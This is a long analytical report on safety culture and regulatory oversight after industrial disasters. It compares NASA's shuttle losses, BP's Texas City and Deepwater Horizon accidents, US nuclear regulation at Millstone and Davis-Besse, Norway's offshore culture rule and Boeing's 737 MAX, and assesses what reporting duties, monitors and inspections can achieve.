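Like Vaughan, the Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". The two accounts differ on whether managers mostly broke the rules or mostly followed them. Marshall did not pass on the launch constraint, though a written rule required it to, which supports the Commission. The evidence for Vaughan is that senior officials at headquarters were briefed on the damage and accepted the same reassurance as everyone else. If she is right, stricter reporting rules would have brought Houston more reports, but many would have described the O-rings as an acceptable risk.

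### NASA's reforms and the loss of Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. The head of the office would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created the office in 1986. It also redesigned the booster joint and, in 1987, opened a confidential reporting system. Employees could send safety concerns to an outside contractor, which removed their names before passing the concerns on.

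The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA's actions differed from the wording of six of the Commission's recommendations. Some of the differences looked like improvements. The Commission wanted a shuttle safety panel that reported to the shuttle programme manager, but NASA had it report to the new head of safety, and officials said this made the panel more independent. Most of the posts and offices the Commission recommended would have appeared on NASA's organisation charts.

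On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, even though the original design requirements did not allow debris to hit them. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers assigned staff to study that strike but did not class it as an in-flight anomaly, although they had done so for earlier foam losses from that part of the tank. As with the O-rings, this decision helped keep a recurring problem from delaying the next launch.

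Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a mandatory need for the pictures. She found nobody who claimed one, and the request to the Defense Department was cancelled. The engineers studying the impact needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious enough to justify asking for them. One of their leaders, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he never sent it to the managers. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

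Rocha's colleagues, like Lund in 1986, had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The confidential reporting system was of little use to them because it relied on written reports that took time to process, the flight lasted only 16 days, and the managers already knew about the foam.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that people throughout the organisation had tolerated foam strikes without enough engineering justification and that the programme's safety staff had again been silent. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's best-known conclusion, that NASA's culture contributed as much to the loss of Columbia as the foam did. The board also found that the head of NASA's safety office set policy and gave advice but lacked the direct authority that the Rogers Commission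 had recommended. Safety staff working on the shuttle still depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding.

NASA never had a truly independent safety office, so the Columbia case offers little evidence about whether one would have changed its culture. The case does show that an organisation can adopt the visible part of a reform, here a senior official with a direct line to the administrator, without the transfer of money and authority that would have made it effective.

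After Columbia, the board recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and all waivers of them, with funding from outside the programme. NASA set up a version of this, and crews began inspecting the heat shield in orbit. The shuttle made 22 more flights without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011. It had lost two of its first 113 missions, and at that rate it would still have had roughly a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely. The clean record is therefore encouraging, but it cannot show that the reforms worked.

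### Texas City and the figures BP watched

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed from a tall vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit, and injured about 180 others.

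The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, found many earlier warnings. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option. Operators had also reported faults in the tower's level instruments before the restart.

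People at the refinery knew that the danger went well beyond one stack. Internal audits had criticised the condition of the equipment, and after three deaths in 2004 managers saw a presentation stating that Texas City was not a safe place to work. In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed the workforce reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe and said they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day. A safety plan from the month of the explosion listed as a key risk that the refinery would kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

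Managers at BP overrode the warnings gradually, through budgets, rather than in a single meeting like Thiokol's caucus. After BP merged with Amoco, the previous owner of the Texas City refinery, BP's headquarters told refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent, although much of the plant at Texas City was already in poor condition. In 2004 executives asked for another 25 per cent cut for the following year.

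BP required its sites to report safety performance, but the figures that mattered most to executives were about personal injuries. The refinery's injury rate was reassuringly low, but it was a poor guide to whether a tower might explode. Some of the contractors in the trailers had just returned from a lunch celebrating a month without an injury that kept anyone off work.

### The Baker Panel and the uncorrected hazards

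At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had not made process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases) a core value at any of the five. It found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. It did not conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

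The panel made ten recommendations, including better leadership, new measures of process safety and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board every year for at least five years. BP accepted them and appointed a panel member, Duane Wilson, as monitor. This gave directors a source of information that did not depend on the refineries' own managers. But his role covered only refineries, and he could not order BP to do anything.

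OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, could order repairs. In September 2005 it fined BP $21 million for more than 300 violations at Texas City, and BP agreed to correct the hazards. The fine equalled about eight hours of BP's profit that year, which was about $22 billion. When inspectors returned in 2009, they cited 270 failures to correct the hazards as agreed and 439 new wilful violations. OSHA proposed a further $87 million in penalties. BP disputed the findings and said it had been complying with the agreement. In 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected hazards and to spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery.

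This result is discouraging for anyone who thinks a duty to act is enough, because BP left hazards uncorrected despite a binding agreement, a monitor and 15 recent deaths. But OSHA discovered those hazards only because the agreement gave inspectors a list to check. BP sold the refinery in 2013, too soon for anyone to judge whether the larger penalty had a lasting effect.

### Deepwater Horizon and the offshore safety rule

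In April 2010 BP was using the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, to finish a well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. They reduced the pressure in the well, and it should have stayed low, but in the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation, took a reassuring reading from a different pipe and declared the test a success. Gas reached the rig that evening and exploded, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

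The presidential commission that investigated the blowout found that there had been useful written warnings. Halliburton, which supplied the cement, had run laboratory tests in February that suggested a similar mix would be unstable. It sent the data to BP in March, but nobody understood the warning, and the commission found no sign that Halliburton had pointed out the problem or that BP had asked about it. Another Transocean crew had narrowly escaped a similar blowout in the North Sea in December 2009. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but the report went to the wrong people and did not reach the crew in the Gulf.

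The clearest similarity to Texas City is that managers were watching injury rates. On the day of the explosion, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. The commission also found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had saved the companies time and money, and that BP had no adequate way of judging the combined risk of those decisions.

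Even so, Deepwater Horizon is a weaker test of the Baker Panel's reforms than Columbia is of the Rogers Commission's. The panel studied refineries, while the blowout happened in BP's exploration business and closely involved two contractors. The blowout shows that BP had not spread the lessons of Texas City far enough across the company, but it does not show that the refineries had failed to improve. The decision on the rig also differed from the one at Thiokol, because the people who misread the test seem to have believed their explanation and were not overruling anyone who had recognised that the well was about to blow out.

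In October 2010 the US government issued a rule requiring offshore operators to have a safety management system, under which they had to analyse hazards, assess changes before making them, maintain critical equipment, investigate incidents and audit the whole system. Regulators had proposed a shorter version in 2009, but BP and other companies objected, arguing that safety statistics showed the industry's voluntary programmes were succeeding. In 2013 the government expanded the rule to give any worker the right to stop dangerous work and to require a procedure for reporting unsafe conditions and audits led by independent auditors.

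Unlike Norway's offshore regulations, which require companies to promote a sound safety culture, the American rule mainly prescribes processes. BP had already begun to introduce such a system company-wide after Texas City, which is a reason not to expect too much from simply having one. The right to stop work goes further, because someone on the rig can use it without persuading a manager. It would have helped Boisjoly more than it would have helped the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, who thought their test had succeeded.

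In 2012 BP also agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and to accept an outside monitor for the safety of its drilling in the Gulf. Hopkins's example of BP's independent safety managers comes from the same period. Because the new rules, criminal penalties, monitors and reorganisation all came within a few years, nobody can separate their effects.

### How much inquiries can prove

All these inquiries began with a disaster, which limits what they can establish about causes. Suppose two of 100 refineries explode, and investigators find that managers at both had ignored warnings. This could help explain why those two exploded if managers at only ten of the 100 had ignored warnings, but not if managers at all 100 had. Investigators who examine only the two that exploded cannot tell which is true. Kroll and colleagues argue that in disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger, people knew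 of the hazards beforehand and failed to act. The documents support this for Challenger, but a list of only disasters cannot show how often people ignore warnings and nothing happens.

Hindsight also makes the important warning easier to pick out. By the time of Columbia, NASA had approved waivers for more than 3,000 of the shuttle's critical items. An investigator who knows that foam destroyed the shuttle can trace the foam problem back through the files, but a manager before the flight had to decide which of several thousand accepted risks deserved attention that week. This makes the earlier decisions to keep flying easier to understand, though it does not excuse Ham's refusal to look at the wing, since taking pictures would have required little effort.

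The NASA inquiries are also less independent of one another than they appear. *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, observes that journalists and academics relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mostly added analysis that confirmed its view that poor communication was to blame. Marshall had an obvious interest in questioning that view, but the point about shared evidence is fair. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents. The board's agreement with her theory therefore does not independently confirm it. The board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, says that the board recognised early on that history and culture were probably involved and broadened its investigation accordingly. That was reasonable, but investigators who look for cultural causes are more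 likely to find them.

Critics can go further and argue that "culture" is only a label that people apply after an accident. Investigators infer a bad culture from a disaster and then use that culture to explain it. The same habits might have earned praise if nothing had gone wrong. Before 1986, many people admired NASA for its confidence and its ability to get things done.

Some of the evidence predates the accidents, which is the best reply to the objection about hindsight. The consultants described the fear at Texas City two months before the explosion, and Boisjoly warned of a fatal accident six months before Challenger. But this reply holds only if similar warnings are less common in organisations that avoid disaster, and accident investigators rarely collect the evidence needed to check that.

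The Baker Panel came closest to doing so, because only one of the five refineries it studied had recently had an explosion. It surveyed the workforce at all five and found that BP had failed to create a trusting, open environment at three of them: Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. The findings differed between sites and included two refineries without a recent explosion, so the panel was not simply inferring a poor culture from the accident. In 2022 a fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers. One accident 15 years later cannot confirm the panel's assessment, but a regulator could test such assessments by recording them across a whole industry and following what happened at each site.

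## Regulators that require findings to be resolved and supervise culture directly

American law has for decades required nuclear plants to correct the faults they find and to report the serious ones. Since 2006 their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has also looked for signs of a weak safety culture during its inspections. Norway goes further on paper, where its rules require offshore oil companies to promote a sound culture.

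### How the American nuclear rules fit together

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Event notification | Emergencies, forced shutdowns and serious equipment failures | A telephone call to the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event |
| Event report | A similar list of events | A written report within 60 days giving the cause, the safety consequences and the planned corrections |
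| Defect report | A defect in a safety component that could create a substantial hazard | Notice to the NRC within two days of a responsible officer learning of it; this binds suppliers as well as plants |
| Corrective action | Any "condition adverse to quality" in safety equipment or work | Prompt correction; for significant conditions, the company must also find the cause and prevent a repeat |
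| Employee protection | A worker raises a safety concern with the employer or the NRC | The employer may not punish the worker, who can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Labor Department |

The corrective action rule, known as Criterion XVI, covers far more than the reporting rules. A worn part that has not yet failed may never meet the threshold for a report, but the company still has to fix it. The rule sets no deadline beyond "promptly", and it does not require the company to tell the NRC. The company has to report a significant condition only to "appropriate levels of management". The NRC learns of most of these findings because its inspectors can read the company's files.

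### One finding from entry to closure

Each plant meets this duty through a corrective action programme, which records each safety finding, ranks it, assigns it to someone and tracks it until it is resolved. Suppose a technician tests a valve in an emergency cooling system and finds that it takes twelve seconds to open, when it should open within ten.

The technician enters the result in the system the same day, as anyone on the site may do. A licensed senior operator then decides whether the cooling system could still do its job. If it could not, the plant's licence typically gives the company a fixed time, such as 72 hours, to repair it or shut the reactor down. A committee of managers ranks the finding, checks whether the company must report it to the NRC and gives it to an engineer with a due date. The engineer may only have to arrange a repair if the fault is minor, but for a significant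 one she has to find the root cause, look for the same fault in similar valves and propose a change to prevent a repeat. A manager closes the entry after the work is done, and for serious findings someone checks months later that the correction worked.

At least two NRC inspectors are based at each site. They review new entries every day and follow some in detail, comparing the technician's test result with the engineer's explanation and the eventual repair. If they conclude that the company was too slow or fixed the wrong thing, they can issue their own finding. The NRC colour-codes these findings by safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red.

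The process is weakest where findings are ranked and closed. A plant can generate thousands of entries a year, most of them trivial, and a committee that ranks a finding too low will send it through a less demanding process. A manager can also close an entry because someone has promised to do the work at the next refuelling, and the work may then be delayed.

*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff, reports 972 findings in ten years under the procedure for checking these programmes, more than under any other inspection procedure. That is still fewer than two a year per site, and only 12 were ranked white. Plants may correct most problems well, or inspectors may miss most failures because they sample only a few files.

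According to King, the industry's annual number of events that could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s. King gives much of the credit to modified equipment and better maintenance. A duty to correct faults could have encouraged both, but every American plant had that duty throughout, so there are no plants without it to compare them with.

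### Millstone and the independent overseer

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had a corrective action programme and a separate office for employees' concerns, but neither worked properly. An engineer, George Galatis, had complained that the plant moved all of one reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool at each refuelling, although the safety analysis behind the reactor's licence assumed it would move only about a third. *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three of the plant's reactors were shut down.

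The NRC then issued two orders. The first, in August, required an independent check of whether the company had corrected its design and management problems. The second, in October, covered the treatment of people who raised concerns. In a review, the NRC (1996) had attributed the persistent problems mainly to the work environment and management failures. Before restarting any reactor, the company had to submit a plan for resolving employees' safety issues and ensuring they could raise them without fear of retaliation. It also had to hire an independent overseer.

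The NRC approved the members of the overseer's team, none of whom could have been directly involved with Millstone before. The team audited the handling of employees' concerns and the investigations of alleged retaliation, monitored corrective actions and surveyed the workforce. It sent its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften them before the NRC saw them.

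The company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that the employee concerns office worked, and that managers could identify and deal with departments where people were still afraid. These tests covered conduct as well as climate, because an auditor can trace what happened to a complaint and to the person who made it.

The company restarted one reactor in the summer of 1998, more than two years after the shutdown, and another in 1999. It never restarted the third. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) presented the NRC staff's recommendation on the order to the commissioners. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield voted to close the order because the company had done what it required and had improved further since the first restart. He also relied on the company's plan to keep commissioning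 outside audits.

Millstone is among the better cases for direct supervision of culture, because the overseer examined how managers treated particular people and the company could not earn money from the plant until the NRC was satisfied. The shutdown cost the company far more than the NRC's 1997 fine of $2.1 million, then a record, so in the terms of the earlier worked example, concealment was no longer the cheaper option.

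The same pressure makes the survey results harder to trust. Employees knew that their jobs depended on a restart, so even frightened ones had a reason to answer favourably. Millstone also could not be compared with a similar plant that had no overseer. The company sold Millstone in 2001, which makes it hard to tell how long any change lasted under the managers who made it.

The regulator had also contributed to the problem. A review of how the agency had handled complaints from Millstone led to eight recommendations, and the NRC (1997) acknowledged that some reforms it had already planned might have prevented the failures if it had made them sooner. The month Travers recommended closing the order, the NRC's chairman commissioned an independent review of the company's 1996 dismissal of several Millstone employees. The NRC's inspector general had questioned how the agency handled claims that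 the company dismissed at least two of them for raising concerns.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to keep the fuel from melting.

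According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, plant owners had considered in 1993 whether undetected nozzle leaks could cause extensive corrosion of this kind. They decided it was unlikely because someone would notice a leak before it did much damage, and the NRC agreed. This reasoning depended on people investigating signs of a leak, and at Davis-Besse they did not do so properly.

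There were many warning signs. Boric acid had built up on the lid for years, and during the 2000 refuelling it was mixed with rust. Staff recorded the deposits in the corrective action programme but did not clean the whole lid or examine the metal underneath. They attributed the acid to leaking joints above the lid, a familiar problem. Rust and acid clogged the air filters inside the reactor building so quickly that workers sometimes replaced them every day or two. In 1990, engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure over the lid to make the lid easier to inspect, but managers kept postponing the job.

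All the duties in the table applied at the time. Criterion XVI required the company to find the cause of a significant problem, but the familiar explanation made the company think it already understood this one. The event-reporting rules covered serious damage to the vessel, but nobody had looked for it. Legal protection was of little use to employees who thought nothing was badly wrong. The inspector's access to the files was not enough. During the 2000 refuelling, the plant had shown an NRC inspector a photograph of the rust and boric acid, which GAO (2004) reproduced.

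The NRC had a later chance to catch the problem. In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, it asked operators how they had inspected theirs and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect again by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked for more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, criticised the agency for abandoning the order. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the earlier inspections, and it paid $28 million.

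Culture and knowledge both failed here, as they had at NASA. People had accepted the deposits as normal, so they never learned how bad the damage was. FirstEnergy's own investigation found that managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* lists the three conclusions of an NRC task force: the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants; the owner had not given safety problems proper attention; and the NRC had not put together what it already knew.

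Before the plant restarted in 2004, FirstEnergy commissioned Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). For five years afterwards it also had to pay for annual outside assessments of operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture. The NRC reviewed all 20 and was satisfied by 2009 that the company had dealt with its organisational problems.

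### Safety culture in NRC inspections

Until then the NRC had mostly avoided judging culture, partly because it did not want to manage the plants itself. In 2006 it revised its inspection programme so that inspectors could link an ordinary finding to a weakness in culture. If a worker did a repair without an approved work order, for example, the inspector could cite the breach and also record that the plant managed its work poorly.

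These labels belong to three groups: how people perform their work, how the plant finds and resolves problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. Under the rules in force around 2011, four or more findings with the same label in 12 months counted as a theme in either of the first two groups. The NRC raised a formal issue only if it also doubted that the plant was dealing with the theme. When a plant's performance becomes much worse, the NRC can send specialists in safety culture. These specialists watch selected work in a structured way and read the plant's own culture assessments from the past five years, according to the NRC's *Inspection Manual*.

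In June 2011 the NRC issued a policy statement that defined safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit to putting safety above competing goals. It listed traits of a good culture, including leaders who show their commitment through their actions and staff who question what they are told. The statement sets out the NRC's expectations but is not a regulation, so inspectors cannot cite a plant for breaching it. In the blog post *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014), a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, mocked the agency for saying that good cultures would be "swell" while requiring nobody to have one.

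That criticism is accurate about the law, but the statement had more effect in practice than the criticism implies. The NRC later developed a shared vocabulary that includes the traits, and inspectors still use it. Under an NRC procedure of May 2026, inspectors are to check whether a company considered those traits when it looked for the cause of a finding more serious than green at its plant. A company therefore has to examine its culture after such a finding, even though no rule requires the culture to be good.

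### A survey of 63 nuclear sites

Staff surveys are of little use to a regulator unless their results are related to how safely plants run. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested for that relationship at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those in operation. The survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen workers and contractors in the summer of 2010, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site.

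The final questionnaire had 60 statements on topics such as managers' commitment, training and willingness to admit mistakes. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with 11 measures of performance for 2010 and for 2011. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative figure here means sites with better survey scores had fewer problems.

| Measure | Correlation with 2010 performance | Correlation with 2011 performance |
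|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings with a culture-related label | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Safety complaints to the NRC from people at the site | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Workplace injury rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall survey score, 13 were statistically significant, and these were moderate in size. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation if the measures were independent, but they are not. The researchers estimated that culture, as the survey measured it, accounted for 7 to 21 per cent of the differences between sites on most measures.

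The weak result for injuries fits what happened at Texas City, where a low injury rate hid the refinery's decay. In both years, complaints to the NRC were more common at sites where staff saw less willingness to question things. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in the plant's own system. A rise in reports to a regulator can therefore be a bad sign, even where more reporting to managers is a good one.

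The study does not show that a better culture caused better performance. Several emergency shutdowns at a site may lower its staff's opinion of their managers, and the 2010 figures include months before the survey began. The 2011 figures avoid that problem, but poor maintenance could still cause both staff unhappiness and frequent shutdowns in both years. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and each person answered only once. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, which owns the survey data.

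All 63 sites operated under the same rules on reporting and correcting faults, but their survey scores differed by more than chance would explain. The rules may have improved the culture at every site, an effect this study could not detect, but they did not make the cultures alike.

### Lighter inspection since 2025

The NRC is now reducing the inspections that let it see how plants handle their own findings. A 2024 law required it to make oversight more efficient, and an executive order by President Trump in May 2025 required it to remove unnecessary burdens. In February 2026 King proposed cutting routine inspection hours at a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245 a year, arguing that the industry's improved record justified the cut. His proposal would also have ended the team inspections of each plant's corrective action programme, held every two years, partly because none of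 the 12 white findings had come from those inspections.

The commissioners approved most of the plan in March but kept the team inspection in a reduced form. The memorandum recording their decision, *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), directed staff to hold the inspection every three years with a smaller team and to limit it to the corrective action programme. The team falls from four people to two and its scope from four areas to one, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy). The commissioners did not adopt an option that would also have kept the team's review of whether employees felt free to raise concerns. However, the NRC procedure issued on 1 September 2026 still directs inspectors to confirm that staff can speak up, and the inspectors based at each plant can examine this.

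The NRC has raised the threshold for recording a finding in a public inspection report, a less visible change that may matter more. A finding now generally requires an actual effect, such as a shutdown or a safety system that would not work. Inspectors will normally treat a problem as minor if it only might make equipment less reliable later, or if it reduces a safety margin without disabling anything, though the company still has to correct it.

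Problems of that kind are often the earliest warnings, and outsiders will see fewer of them. Inspectors attach culture labels to the findings they document, so they will also have fewer labels from which to identify a pattern. King acknowledges this drawback and lists others, including a greater chance of missing hidden faults and a delay in noticing that a plant is getting worse. His paper's sign-off page records that the region that oversees Davis-Besse did not concur.

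Supporters of the cuts can point to better performance and to the inspectors who will stay at every plant. They can also argue that large team inspections took a lot of time for what they found. But those inspections may also have prevented problems that would otherwise have become findings. The CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

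The NRC plans to assess the changes by December 2028. The assessment will be a useful test of whether good habits survive lighter enforcement, but it can't rely on the number of findings, because the new threshold would reduce that number even if nothing at the plants changed. Sudden shutdowns, repeated equipment failures and repair times would be better measures. The duty to correct could also change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that touches on quality assurance, the part of the rules that includes Criterion XVI.

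### Norway's requirement for a sound culture

Norway's rule on safety culture in its offshore industry dates from 2002. Under the framework regulations, "a sound health, safety and environment culture" covering all phases and activities "shall be encouraged through continuous work to reduce risk". Companies must keep working on their culture, but the rule does not specify what they must achieve or prescribe a survey, programme or score.

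The regulator, called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024 and now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, enforces the safety culture requirement mainly through audits and discussion. It can order a company to correct a breach, impose fines that grow until the company complies, or stop an operation. It usually bases its orders on more concrete failings than poor culture, such as poor planning or a missing risk assessment.

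In November 2004, gas escaped from a well under the Snorre A platform, run by Statoil (now Equinor), while 216 people were on board, and it could easily have ignited. Statoil took measures to prevent another such incident, but in May 2010 it lost control of a well at its Gullfaks C platform. The regulator then ordered the company to commission an independent study of why its earlier measures had not worked as intended. Such an order addresses culture without requiring an inspector to grade it, because the company has to explain why it failed to learn. But the order came only after a second near-disaster, eight years after the culture rule took effect.

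Norway's auditor general reported in January 2019 that the regulator did not check well enough whether companies had corrected their breaches and was slow to use its stronger powers. The culture rule had not made up for weak follow-up, which was also a problem at Davis-Besse.

The regulator also runs one of the longest series of safety surveys in any industry. It has surveyed offshore workers every two years since 2001, asking among other things whether they can stop dangerous work and whether production comes before safety in practice. Their answers generally improved over the first decade, worsened in the mid-2010s, when a fall in the oil price led companies to cut thousands of jobs, and improved again in 2019.

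The rule stayed in force throughout, so it cannot explain both the improvement and the decline. It may have limited the decline, but again there is no comparison group. In many survey rounds, well under half of the workforce replied. Significant gas leaks fell from around 40 a year at the start of the century to about ten in 2007, which is better evidence of safer operation, but the industry was running a campaign against leaks at the time. Norwegian law also gives elected safety representatives the power to halt dangerous work, which may help ordinary workers more than the rule on culture does.

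### Whether a regulator can inspect culture

Many engineers and lawyers think that regulators should not supervise culture. Two inspectors who see the same practices may infer different assumptions from them, and companies can train staff to use the approved vocabulary, which would be a new form of decoupling. A vague rule is also unfair to companies because they cannot tell in advance whether they are complying.

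The NRC's records give this objection some support. Its four regional offices differed widely in how many green findings they wrote, and the gap was largest in 2013, before guidance and training narrowed it. If inspectors had trouble agreeing on whether a fault was more than minor, they would find it even harder to agree on whether it showed that managers were complacent.

Inspectors can assess culture by checking whether the same fault keeps returning, how long repairs wait, who extended the deadline and what happened to the last person who complained. The overseer at Millstone investigated questions of this kind, and the 63-site survey suggests that employees' opinions of their plant are informative about how it runs. Such evidence can help a regulator decide where to look more closely and whose explanations to doubt, but it would not justify fining a company for having the wrong culture.

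At Davis-Besse, an inspector had already seen a photograph of the rust, so inspecting culture more closely would not necessarily have helped. The regulator needed to ask what was under the deposits and insist on an answer before the plant ran again. The regulator's own culture therefore matters too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with repeatedly stepping in to restore good cultures at nuclear plants. But it also cites surveys in which an unacceptably large share of the agency's staff feared reprisals. An inspector with that fear may hesitate to challenge a manager who wants to let a plant keep running.

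## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that some Boeing employees had known about weaknesses in the software involved. Congress, federal prosecutors and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), imposed new duties on the company, some intended to repair its culture. In January 2024, when several of these duties had been in force for about three years, a panel blew off another new 737 MAX in flight.

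### What people at Boeing knew

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved a control surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In 2016 engineers extended the software from high speeds to low ones and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so false readings from one sensor could trigger it repeatedly, as happened on both flights that crashed.

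In September 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives reported that there had been warnings inside Boeing. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay he judged would have been catastrophic. The design assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could activate the software, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

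Boeing also had commercial reasons to present the software as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling the software a new function could mean more certification work and training. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version had important differences that pilots did not know about. The House committee concluded that Boeing's leaders had put production ahead of safety, according to Zonebourse's *Boeing : huit ans après les crashs des 737 MAX*.

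Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed. The group believed that the software worked only at high speed. One of the technical pilots discovered in November 2016 that this was no longer true, but neither of them told the group, and its report on training did not mention the software. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, and prosecutors charged no other individual over the crashes.

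The Transportation Department's inspector general found, however, that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the software's wider role, but that key certification engineers and the training group did not. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

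Part of the problem was that the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees. More than 1,000 of them approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft as the FAA's delegates. The law treats delegates as independent of Boeing while they do this work, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them. In a company survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

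### The duties that followed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and how it could fail. A company that knowingly withholds such information faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Deceiving the FAA was already a crime, but the new duty makes it harder to argue that software like MCAS is too minor to mention.

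The Act also protects delegates. Suppose a delegate refuses to approve a plane because of a loose hydraulic line, and a supervisor threatens her. The supervisor has broken the law and faces a civil penalty. She must report the threat to a designated office at Boeing, which must investigate and inform the FAA. Boeing may not stop her from talking to the FAA directly, and the Act extends federal whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. But the process relies on her being willing to accuse a colleague while Boeing still controls her career.

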